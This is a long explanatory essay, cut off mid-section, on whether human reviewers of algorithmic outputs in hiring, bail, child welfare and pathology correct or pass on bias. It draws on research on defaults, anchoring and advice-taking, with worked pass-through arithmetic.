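# Does human review of algorithmic outputs correct bias or pass it on?

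## What is human review of algorithmic outputs supposed to do?

In human review of algorithmic outputs, a person sees what an algorithm has produced and can accept or change it before it takes effect. Employers use this kind of review when screening job applicants, courts when setting bail, and child welfare agencies when choosing which families to investigate. Algorithms make mistakes and can treat some groups worse than others. The hope is that a person who can read the file and overrule the algorithm will catch these problems, and legislators have begun to pass laws that rely on human review to do so.

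In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to act as recruiters. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people for interview. Simulated hiring software had tagged two of the CVs "recommended". Four of the CVs were about equally good, two from White applicants and two from Black, Hispanic or Asian applicants. The fifth came from someone plainly unqualified. In one version of the task, the software tagged one White and one non-White applicant. In another, it tagged only the two White applicants.

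The recruiter is deciding on a single shortlist and cannot tell from it whether the software is biased, because the bias exists only as a pattern across many shortlists. Even a program that picked two of the four qualified applicants at random would choose the two White ones one time in six.

A built-in preference is any systematic leaning of this sort, whether towards a group, a value or a kind of error. A disparity is a difference that such a preference produces between groups in the rate of some decision, such as interview invitations. An override is a reviewer's departure from what the software recommends, and review can change something only through overrides.

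The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts human involvement as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. It also warns organisations against treating the reviewer as a safety net that excuses a defective system.

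### Scores, recommendations and defaults

Algorithms produce different kinds of output for people to review, and these are often treated as the same. The differences are easy to see in Kentucky's courts, because the state introduced each kind at a different time. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes the checklist that court staff used from March 2011. Its twelve questions gave each arrested person between 0 and 24 points, including 7 for a new charge while another case was pending and 2 for lacking a settled local address. Judges learned whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk, and then decided about bail. This kind of output is a score, which estimates something, here the chance that a defendant will miss court or commit another offence, but does not recommend a decision.

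In June 2011 the state legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, but a total of 13 now came with a proposed action, while a total of 14 did not. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) calls a recommendation a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and points out that many different recommendations fit the same prediction, so somebody has to choose one. Even without a recommendation, a score can sway the person who reads it if it works as an anchor, which is a number seen before making a judgment that pulls the judgment towards itself.

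A default, an option that takes effect or is already selected unless the person changes it, is stronger still. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child welfare hotline decide whether a call should lead to an investigation, and a risk tool shows them a score from 1 to 20. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a call gets the label "mandatory screen-in" when the tool's score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18. The investigation then goes ahead unless a supervisor approves an override. The recruiter's tags would likewise become a default if the software ticked the two names in advance and left the recruiter to untick them.

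An algorithm's output can also take effect without any human review. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) examines a Kentucky programme, phased in between 2013 and 2017, that released people with certain minor charges and low risk scores before any judge had looked at their case.

### What there is to correct

Amazon's hiring tool is the usual example of a disparity that an algorithm learns from data without anyone choosing it. Reuters reported in 2018 that the internal tool had discriminated against female applicants, and *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) traces the bias to the historical data from which the tool learned. Correcting such a bias means finding and reversing the decisions that group membership changed. Reviewers can test for it by changing only the name on a CV and seeing whether the output changes. Correction is harder where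 groups differ in ways that a decision may properly take into account, because nobody knows how large a gap a fair process would leave, or whether it would leave one at all.

A value choice is different because someone made it, or at least approved it. The EDPS gives the example of software that allocates wages to favour the provider's profits at the workers' expense. Such a system can be perfectly accurate and do exactly what its owner wants, so more data will not expose an error, and a reviewer who shares the owner's priorities will find nothing to change. Correcting it means weighing the parties' interests differently, which raises a question of authority that Amazon's tool does not. Kentucky's legislature also made a value choice when it recommended release without money bail. Statistics cannot settle whether a judge who overrode that recommendation was correcting the legislature or frustrating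 it.

The line between 13 and 14 points is also a threshold, and moving it trades one error for another. Lowering it would give judges fewer recommendations of leniency and probably lead them to jail more people who would have come to court. Raising it would probably lead them to release more people who fail to appear. No threshold removes both errors. Dane County in Wisconsin makes this trade-off explicit in its bail recommendations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the county's fixed formula, which combines three risk scores with other information, including how much misbehaviour the jurisdiction will tolerate.

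Correcting a threshold means moving it for everyone. A reviewer who works case by case can only approximate this by overriding mostly in one direction, and experience is a poor guide to which direction to choose. McKay observes that a decision-maker's mistake becomes visible only after a lenient choice. Court records show when a released defendant misses court, but they can't show that a jailed defendant would have attended.

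### Three comparisons

To find out whether review corrects anything, a researcher needs to know what the algorithm would decide alone, what the person would decide alone, and what the person would decide with the algorithm's output. Ben-Michael and colleagues formalize this comparison. Studies often report only two of the three, and their conclusions can depend on which two they report.

For example, in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated the share of reported children whose cases Allegheny County would send for investigation under each arrangement. They excluded calls on which workers had no choice.

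| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers removed more than half of the disparity that the tool alone would have produced, which left the disparity almost the same as it had been before the agency adopted the tool. The overall rates alone cannot show whether the workers weighed the scores and corrected them or largely disregarded them, although De-Arteaga and colleagues did find that screening decisions shifted after the tool was introduced. The "before" row also comes from an earlier period, so other changes at the agency may have affected the comparison. Random assignment, which Dane County used, avoids that problem.

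Pass-through measures how much of an algorithm's preference reaches the final decision. It is the change in final decisions divided by the change in recommendations that caused it. A value of 1 means reviewers transmit all of the preference, and 0 means they transmit none. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4. Pass-through was therefore about 0.1, although this before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed. Pass-through was much higher in the CV task. For high-status jobs, the probability that participants chose mostly White candidates rose from 9% to 90% when the tags moved from the two non-White applicants to the two White ones, a pass-through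 of about 0.8.

When an algorithm supplies only a score, there is no recommended decision to use in the denominator. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) use a related measure called algorithmic sensitivity, which is how much the chance of a favourable decision changes when the reviewer sees a higher score instead of a lower one for the same person. The measure suits university admissions because it doesn't require agreement on the right decision. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see for each of 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The two scores differed for 73% of the applicants, on average by about two steps on a ten-step scale. For those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.4 percentage points, which is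 too small to distinguish from zero.

Low pass-through is not necessarily good, because a reviewer who ignores the algorithm blocks its good recommendations along with its bad ones and keeps any bias they already had. *Better Together?*, a field experiment in child protection published in 2025, notes that algorithms may be less biased than the people who currently make the decisions.

### The arithmetic of overriding

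How much overriding would it take to remove a disparity? Suppose an algorithm recommends a share r of some group for interview. Reviewers turn down a share u of the people it recommended and let through a share v of the people it rejected. Those who end up with an interview are the recommended applicants who survive review, r(1 − u), plus the rejected applicants whom reviewers rescue, (1 − r)v. Added together:

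final rate = r(1 − u − v) + v

Now take two groups with recommendation rates r₁ and r₂, and let the reviewers treat both alike, with the same u and the same v. When one rate is subtracted from the other, the v at the end drops out:

final gap = (r₁ − r₂)(1 − u − v)

So even-handed overriding shrinks the gap to 1 − u − v times its original size. It closes the gap only if u + v = 1. In that case, recommended and rejected applicants have the same chance of an interview, as if the reviewers had not seen the recommendations.

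Suppose an algorithm recommends 60% of one group and 40% of another, and reviewers reverse 10% of the positive and negative recommendations in each group. The final rates are 58% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Even if reviewers reversed a quarter of all recommendations, a 10-point gap would remain.

Suppose instead that the reviewers want to raise the second group to 58% and leave the first where it is. Of every 100 applicants in the second group, the algorithm recommends 40, and reviewers uphold 36 of those recommendations. The other 22 must come from the 60 applicants the algorithm rejected, so reviewers must overturn about 37% of that group's rejections. In the first group they overturn 10%, or 4 out of 40. (To bring the first group down to 42% instead, reviewers would have to turn down about 37% of its recommended applicants.) Random overriding reduces a bias but doesn't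 eliminate it. To do that, reviewers must either target their overrides or disregard the recommendations altogether. Even with targeted overrides, the formula measures only rates, so it cannot show whether the reviewers chose the right 22 applicants.

If u and v stay fixed when the algorithm's recommendations change, 1 − u − v is also the pass-through. In real data it can overstate the pass-through, because a reviewer and an algorithm that look at the same facts will often agree without either influencing the other. In the Dane County trial, when the judge saw the recommendations, the judge overturned 162 of 335 recommendations of cash bail (48%) and 70 of 613 recommendations of release without it (11%), so 1 − u − v was 0.40. When the judge did not see them, the judge's decisions differed from what the formula would have recommended in 57% and 15% of cases, which gives 0.28. Most of the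 agreement would therefore have occurred without showing the recommendations. Showing them added about 0.12, which is the better rough estimate of pass-through. The judge also overturned harsh recommendations about four times as often as lenient ones, as a reviewer with a different threshold would.

Reviewers can err in two familiar ways. Automation bias means following an automated output despite other evidence against it, which keeps u and v low in the cases where they should be high. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. It raises u and v indiscriminately, so a disparity may shrink somewhat while the decisions get worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most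 of them chose which recommendations to override no better than chance.

Correcting bias requires selective override, which means overriding more often for one group or in one direction than another, but selective override can also increase bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, cites work on sentencing in which a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. Even a small amount of selective override can undo the benefit of dilution. In the example above, if reviewers turn down 20% of the second group's recommended applicants instead of 10%, that group's final rate falls to 38%, and the gap returns to 20 points.

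## What do default settings do to people's choices?

Researchers have been measuring how strongly defaults sway decisions for more than two decades, mostly by studying people who were choosing for themselves.

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. The default was not to donate for one group and to donate for another, while a third group had to choose without a default. People given a default could change it with one click. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 82% chose to donate when that was the default, 79% when there was no default, and 42% when the default was not to donate.

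Switching everybody's default from "no" to "yes" raises the share of people whose preset answer is "yes" by 100 percentage points. The share who chose to donate rose by 40 points, so pass-through was 0.4. Almost all of that difference came from the default of not donating, which lowered the share by 37 points compared with having no default. The default of donating raised it by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. Most of these people were already willing to donate, so that default had little left to change.

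Johnson and Goldstein also compared 11 European countries and found a far wider gap, which Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) summarize in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*. In the seven countries with an opt-out system, where residents count as donors unless they object, 98% on average had not objected. In the four with an opt-in system, about 15% had signed up. Leaving the default took more than a click in these countries, and the 98% includes everyone who never thought about the matter.

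In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed the default for its 401(k) plan, a workplace retirement account. Employees had previously had to fill in a form or telephone to join. The company automatically enrolled everyone hired from 1 April 1998 unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. Madrian and Shea compared these employees with people hired during the previous year, who could also join from 1 April 1998 but still had to sign up. White and colleagues put participation at 86% with automatic enrolment and 50% without, a pass-through of 0.36.

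Automatic enrollment got people into the plan, but it also kept many of them at a low contribution rate. A substantial fraction of those enrolled automatically kept both the default 3% rate and the default fund, a combination very few earlier recruits had chosen. After a year's service, the company added 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of pay, so employees who stayed at 3% received only half of the available match.

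### Three explanations

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, work with three channels that psychologists had proposed: endorsement, ease and endowment.

Endorsement means people read the default as advice from whoever set it. Madrian and Shea concluded that many employees took the default 3% rate and money market fund as investment advice from the company. If this is right, a default should have less effect on people who distrust whoever set it, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study that found this. White and colleagues list another, on products such as computers and holiday packages, in which sceptical consumers moved away from the preset options.

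Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort than leaving it. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement. The default stayed the same but became much harder to leave. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, switching took only one click, so effort can explain very little of the default's effect.

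Endowment means that people treat the preset option as something they already have, and judge the alternatives by what they would lose by giving it up. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues describe, researchers arbitrarily labelled a policy option the "status quo", and the label alone made it more attractive.

To see which channels matter, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly the design of each published default study was likely to trigger endorsement, endowment and ease. Each one-point increase in the rating for endorsement or endowment went with a default effect about 0.3 standard deviations larger. Ratings for ease were not associated with the size of the effect.

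I don't conclude from this that effort is unimportant, and neither do the researchers. The coders were guessing at people's psychology from descriptions of forms, and they agreed only moderately about endorsement and ease. Experimenters also rarely vary how hard it is to leave a default, so there was little variation to learn from. Endorsement has the firmest support of the three. The result for endowment weakens under a stricter statistical method, and ease remains largely untested.

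### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people and found that choices moved towards the default by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). In the 38 sets where people answered yes or no, uptake was on average 27 percentage points higher when "yes" was the default.

The same d means different things at different starting points. For yes-or-no choices, the usual conversion from two uptake rates p₁ and p₂ is:

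d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By this formula, an effect of 0.68 raises uptake from 10% to 38%, from 50% to 81%, or from 80% to 98%. The last increase is the smallest because most people had already taken up the option.

The effects also varied very widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive, ten were too small to distinguish from zero, and two were negative. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and probably smaller ones on environmental choices, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment. Even after Jachimowicz and colleagues accounted for the subject, the study design and the three channels, most of the variation remained unexplained. The effect of an organisation's own default could therefore be far from the 27-point average.

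Published averages may also be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, but they warn that such tests are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

The evidence is weaker for nudges in general, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 effects found an average effect of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unfavourable results went unpublished, and the average fell to 0.04. For interventions in the "structure" of a choice, the category closest to defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43, so it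 remains unclear whether these interventions have an average effect.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), an analysis on a research blog, disputes the near-zero reading. The correction assumes that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91% of the reported effects are positive and many are small, a curve centred near zero fits only if a great many negative results went unpublished. But the same data would also arise if most nudges did a little, some did a lot and few backfired, and the statistics can't distinguish the two explanations. Without the assumption of symmetry, the corrected average is 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60, but it covers only positive results, so it must be higher than an overall average. Data Colada, another research blog, argues that averaging such different studies produces a meaningless number.

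The dispute is about the average effect of defaults, and both sides accept that effects vary. For human review, knowing when defaults have strong effects is more useful than knowing the average.

### Time to decide

White and colleagues suspected that defaults influence people most when they are in a hurry. They gave participants ten cents and asked whether they would donate it to a children's cancer charity, with either "donate" or "don't donate" preset. Some participants had two seconds to answer and others had as long as they liked.

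White and colleagues pooled these experiments with their pilot studies, which gave them data on 2,359 people. Under time pressure, 78% donated when donating was the default and 33% when it was not. Without time pressure, the figures were 61% and 51%. Pass-through, the difference between the two rates, was therefore 0.45 with time pressure and 0.10 without it.

A two-second limit barely leaves time to read the options and move a mouse, so some participants may have wanted to switch from the default but run out of time. Those with unlimited time took only about six seconds on average. Two earlier experiments on longer decisions found no effect of time. One compared people who took about 20 seconds with people who took about a minute, and the other compared groups that averaged four and a half and five minutes. The employees Madrian and Shea studied could change their contributions whenever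 they liked, and many still kept the default.

A reviewer who clicks through cases in seconds is therefore likely to accept the defaults, but five minutes per case may not be much better than one. The recruiters in the CV task had four minutes for each shortlist and still mostly followed the software's tags, even though the tags were not defaults.

In their last experiment, White and colleagues told only some participants about the two-second limit. The default shifted donations by 65 points among those who didn't know about the limit and by 46 among those who did. The researchers suggest that people who knew made some effort to correct for the default's influence.

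### Savings that fade

Automatic enrolment seems to make less difference after a few years than after a few months, because many people eventually sign up on their own. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that among employees who had to sign up for themselves, about 25% were participating after one month and 80% after 20 months.

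Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, calculated how this and other leaks affect savings. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting forward from the first year, as early studies did, would put the gain in savings at 2.6% of income, but the full calculation put it at 0.6%.

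Employees also changed jobs often, and many left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. Those who left cashed out 42% of their balances. Many people also rejected the automatic increases. Across 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third. An earlier study put acceptance at about 85%, but mostly because it counted people who had not yet opted out before the first increase was due.

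### Registered donors and actual donors

Organ donation has a different gap, between what is registered and what happens in hospitals. Dallacker and colleagues studied the switch from opt-in to opt-out in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. After accounting for the general upward trend and the pandemic, they found no increase in deceased donors, either immediate or gradual.

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 7%, too little to distinguish from zero, while living donors fell by 29%. The paper's surveys and experiments suggest one reason is that people are more likely to believe there are already enough organs under an opt-out system.

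The effect of opt-out defaults on organ donor registration is much clearer than any effect on transplants. Researchers disagree about how much these defaults, also called presumed consent, reduce the organ shortage. Schulze Spuentrup (2023) estimates that they reduce it considerably but cannot end it. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospital services that procure and transplant organs.

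*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures, covering England and the Netherlands, which both switched to opt-out consent in 2020. In England, the share of families who consented when staff approached them fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the new law probably did not cause the fall. Public opinion of the health service worsened sharply over the same period.

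The Netherlands asked every adult to register a choice about organ donation and recorded "no objection" for those who didn't reply. More people then registered a refusal. Among potential donors with a known registration status, the share with an explicit "no" rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. Overall consent among potential donors stayed at about 35%.

### Deciding for someone else

Families in these two countries are in a position somewhat like a reviewer's, because they can stop an outcome that the system proposes for someone else. Dutch families generally supported donation when their relative had registered a "yes", but declined in more than half of cases when the register showed only "no objection". English families also declined in more than half of the cases where the law presumed consent. They did not regard presumed consent as the dead person's own choice, and many saw themselves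 as the main decision-makers. This fits the endorsement explanation, since families have little reason to follow a default that records only silence.

Parents can resist a default too. In a study cited by White and colleagues, 52% of parents accepted the human papillomavirus vaccine for their sons when vaccination was the default, compared with 75% when it was not. White and colleagues attribute the lower acceptance to the time parents take over such decisions, but parents might also have reacted this way because they felt steered.

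Parents and relatives have a personal stake that a reviewer lacks, and they usually make such a decision once. A doctor whose prescribing software fills in a drug and a quantity is more like a reviewer, because the doctor is trained and makes the same kind of decision for many patients. Training should help the doctor notice an unsuitable default, but a full waiting room makes it tempting to accept one. Studies of parents and relatives cannot show whether training or time pressure matters more.

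### From choosers to reviewers

People who review algorithmic outputs probably also take the default as a recommendation. The default usually comes from a system that their employer bought or built, and they may reasonably assume that somebody tested it. The employees Madrian and Shea studied treated a preset savings rate as advice, and reviewers have more reason to treat a software output that way when it is presented as an expert assessment.

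The effort of changing a default should also discourage reviewers from overriding an algorithm, and organisations often add to that effort. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, for example, need a supervisor's approval to override a "mandatory screen-in", which takes far more effort than a click. Judges may face a similar burden when a bail recommendation works as a default. It is less certain that the endowment effect applies, because reviewers don't personally gain or lose what is being decided.

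The main difference is that reviewers are expected to question the default, whereas the new employees were not asked to evaluate their pension plan. Reviewers may also have to justify their decisions, which could make them more or less likely to accept the default. If they must give reasons for every decision, even accepting the default takes some thought, but if only overrides require reasons, they can accept it without explanation.

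Employees who missed the first chance to enrol in a retirement savings plan could join later, and most did, which slowly corrected the effect of the default. Human review has no similar correction, because a reviewer usually sees a case once and a rejected job applicant cannot opt back in.

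## Does a number from an algorithm act as an anchor?

Unlike a default, a risk score does not take effect without a reviewer's decision, but it can still influence that decision if it acts as an anchor. In the best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked for their best estimate. People who had seen 10 guessed 25% on average, while those who had seen 65 guessed 45%.

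Many later experiments use the same two questions. Researchers often report the result as an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, that is 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. The index is pass-through for numbers.

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes a German experiment that used dice instead of a wheel and asked for a criminal sentence instead of an answer to a geography question. Junior lawyers read a realistic file on a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand, in months on probation, and wrote the total on their own questionnaires. The dice were loaded to give either three or nine. Those who rolled nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, and those who rolled three gave about five, so a six-month difference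 in the demand led to a difference of about three months in the sentence. Yet 79% of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision.

Retellings often wrongly describe these lawyers as judges. The researchers also tested practising judges and prosecutors, who had 13 years' experience on average, but told them that the demand was random instead of having them roll dice for it. They too gave longer sentences after the higher number. Englich reports that across this line of research, experienced judges were as susceptible to anchoring as junior lawyers and felt much more certain of their judgments.

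### Why would an irrelevant number matter?

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible value and stop too soon. Suppose a judge would accept any sentence between four and ten months. The judge would stop at ten months if the anchor were twelve, and at four if it were one.

Selective retrieval explains the effect by what people remember. On this account, considering whether nine months is right brings to mind reasons for a harsh sentence, and the judge still has those reasons in mind when picking a number. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the original report of the dice experiment, supports this with another study, in which incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one.

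People may also treat the number as a hint, since a number in a case file is usually there for a reason. A real prosecutor's demand reflects legal expertise, so a judge who moves towards it may be acting sensibly. Hint-taking cannot explain the dice result unless the lawyers doubted that their throw was random. But it probably adds to the effect elsewhere, because anchors with some relevance to the question tend to influence people more than random ones.

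The explanations have different implications for human review. If the problem is insufficient adjustment, reviewers need more time. If the problem is retrieval, a high score changes which parts of the file a reviewer dwells on, and extra time might only produce more arguments for the score. If the number works as a hint, following it may not be a mistake.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested the first explanation in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 898 people. If people adjust away from an anchor step by step, rushing them should leave their estimates closer to it. In one experiment, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number about half or twice the true length. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by 1,507 km when people had unlimited time and by 1,629 km when they had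 to hurry. The difference between these two gaps could easily be chance. Another experiment, with a seven-second limit, also found anchoring but no effect of time pressure.

In the other two experiments, people clicked on a line or chose between two answers, and the usual anchoring effect disappeared. When people clicked on a line, their estimates moved away from the anchor. The river experiment could not reliably detect an effect of time smaller than medium-sized, so a small one remains possible. Still, Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the adjustment model. They also consider selective retrieval falsified, citing work by other researchers.

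Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, describe another possible explanation, called scale distortion, in which the anchor changes how a person turns their impression of a case into a number but not the impression itself. Five months sounds lenient to someone who has just heard "nine months". This would fit the finding that anchoring disappeared when people did not have to type a number. It would also mean that a reviewer who only has to say yes or no is less susceptible to anchoring than one who must write down a risk estimate.

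### How strong is the pull?

Researchers agree that anchoring happens but disagree about why. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, includes 1,280 comparisons of high anchors with low ones. The average difference was 0.825 standard deviations (Hedges' g), and it remained large after corrections for extensive publication bias. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that about 80% of people who see the high anchor give a higher estimate than the average person who sees the low one.

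Anchoring is weaker, and sometimes absent, when the anchor is random, when it measures something other than what people are estimating, or when people happen to see it without comparing it with anything. Debiasing interventions are also associated with smaller effects. An algorithm's risk score has few of the features that weaken anchoring. It is about the case at hand and usually has some predictive value, and the reviewer is supposed to consider it.

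Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. The average effect was d = 0.58 in studies with a control group that saw no anchor, and d = 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is probably larger because those studies compare a high anchor with a low one, which pull estimates in opposite directions. Publication bias may have inflated both figures. They also found preliminary signs that the effect depends on legal expertise and the anchor's relevance, so Englich's conclusion that expertise offers no protection may be too strong.

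Anchors have less effect when people say what they would pay for something, or accept for giving it up. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides) combined 53 studies of such valuations and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the answer, equivalent to a d of about 0.55. Early studies had reported larger effects. The correlation was 0.21 for explicitly random anchors and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the item, such as a price that someone else had paid.

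It is unclear whether paying people for accuracy weakens anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates incentives with smaller effects, but its preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes a new preregistered study of 1,968 people in which incentives did not weaken anchoring. Li and colleagues also found no clear effect of incentives after accounting for other features of the studies.

Paying people for accuracy did change how they used an AI's answers in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In one experiment, 35% of participants without AI advice declined to answer, compared with 1% of those with it. Payment raised that 1% only to 7%. But across several experiments, payment made people with AI advice more accurate, because they overrode it more often. People who have a reason to check advice may be able to reject it when it looks wrong, yet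 still not notice when a reasonable-looking number influences them.

### Altered risk scores

COMPAS is software that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Researchers tested its influence by showing online workers short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The workers gave each defendant a risk score and predicted whether the defendant would commit a new crime within two years. They earned a bonus if more than 65% of their predictions were correct.

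In a first experiment with 225 workers, seeing COMPAS scores did not seem to affect accuracy. Those who saw the scores were right 51.0% of the time and those who did not were right 54.2% of the time, a gap small enough to be chance. Adding a warning that the scores might be unfair to minorities did not significantly change accuracy either. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time, so workers could have been more accurate by following it.

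Accuracy is a poor measure of influence, though, because a score can improve some predictions and worsen others. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore lowered every COMPAS score by three points for one group and raised every score by three for the other, within limits of 0 and 10. The profiles were otherwise identical. The group that saw lowered scores gave the defendants an average risk score of 3.88, and the group that saw raised scores gave them 5.96.

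The researchers report an average anchoring index of 57% across the 40 defendants, but the group averages suggest a lower figure. The displayed scores differed by at most six points, and a shift of 2.08 points is 35% of six. The limits narrowed some of the gaps, which raises the percentage, but the average gap would have had to be under four points to reach 57%. Averaging each defendant's index can also give a different result from dividing the group averages. Even at 35%, people who could read the charge and the criminal record passed on about a third of an error that the researchers had invented.

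The participants were members of the public rating strangers on a screen, not judges setting bail. They had been told that the score came from machine-learning software built to predict reoffending, and they couldn't have known that somebody had altered it, so moving their ratings towards it was not foolish.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

Experts reviewing a real AI system's estimates also move towards them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

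The researchers then calculated how well a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate predicted the expert's final answer. They did this for all the images, and separately for those with and without the countdown and for those where the AI's estimate was closer to or further from the truth than the expert's first estimate.

| Images | Weight on expert's first estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
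|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time pressure | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Time pressure | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. They were better than chance at telling good advice from bad, but still gave bad advice a weight of 0.30. This means that if the AI's estimate was 20 points higher on an image where its advice was bad, the expert's final answer was typically about 6 points higher.

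The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. It did less well around the threshold of 25% tumour cells required for direct DNA sequencing, one common use of these estimates. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert moved an estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

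These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. No group repeated the task without the AI, and experts who look at an image twice rarely give exactly the same answer. A second look may bring an expert's estimate closer to the truth, and therefore closer to an accurate AI's estimate, even if the expert ignores the AI. That would inflate the weight of 0.74 in particular. Time pressure may also have made the first estimates less reliable, leading experts to give them less weight.

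Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, avoided this problem by assigning advice at random. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their original choice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations reached the final portfolios. Most participants followed the advice only in part; 81% revised their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommended one. A short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect on how much it influenced the final portfolios.

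Not every score acts as an anchor. The admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' trial were no more likely to admit an applicant when they saw the higher of two scores. This may be because they had to accept or reject someone based on a whole application, whereas the online workers, pathologists and pension savers all answered in the same units as the algorithm. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 when the anchor and the answer used different scales or dimensions, compared with 0.28 when they matched. But admissions officers differ from the other groups in many other ways, which could also explain the result. Determining how scores affect real bail decisions requires evidence from the courts.

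### Anchoring or sensible updating?

Moving towards a number is not in itself a bias. A pathologist who learns that a fairly accurate system disagrees should usually reconsider. Researchers on advice measure how far people move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

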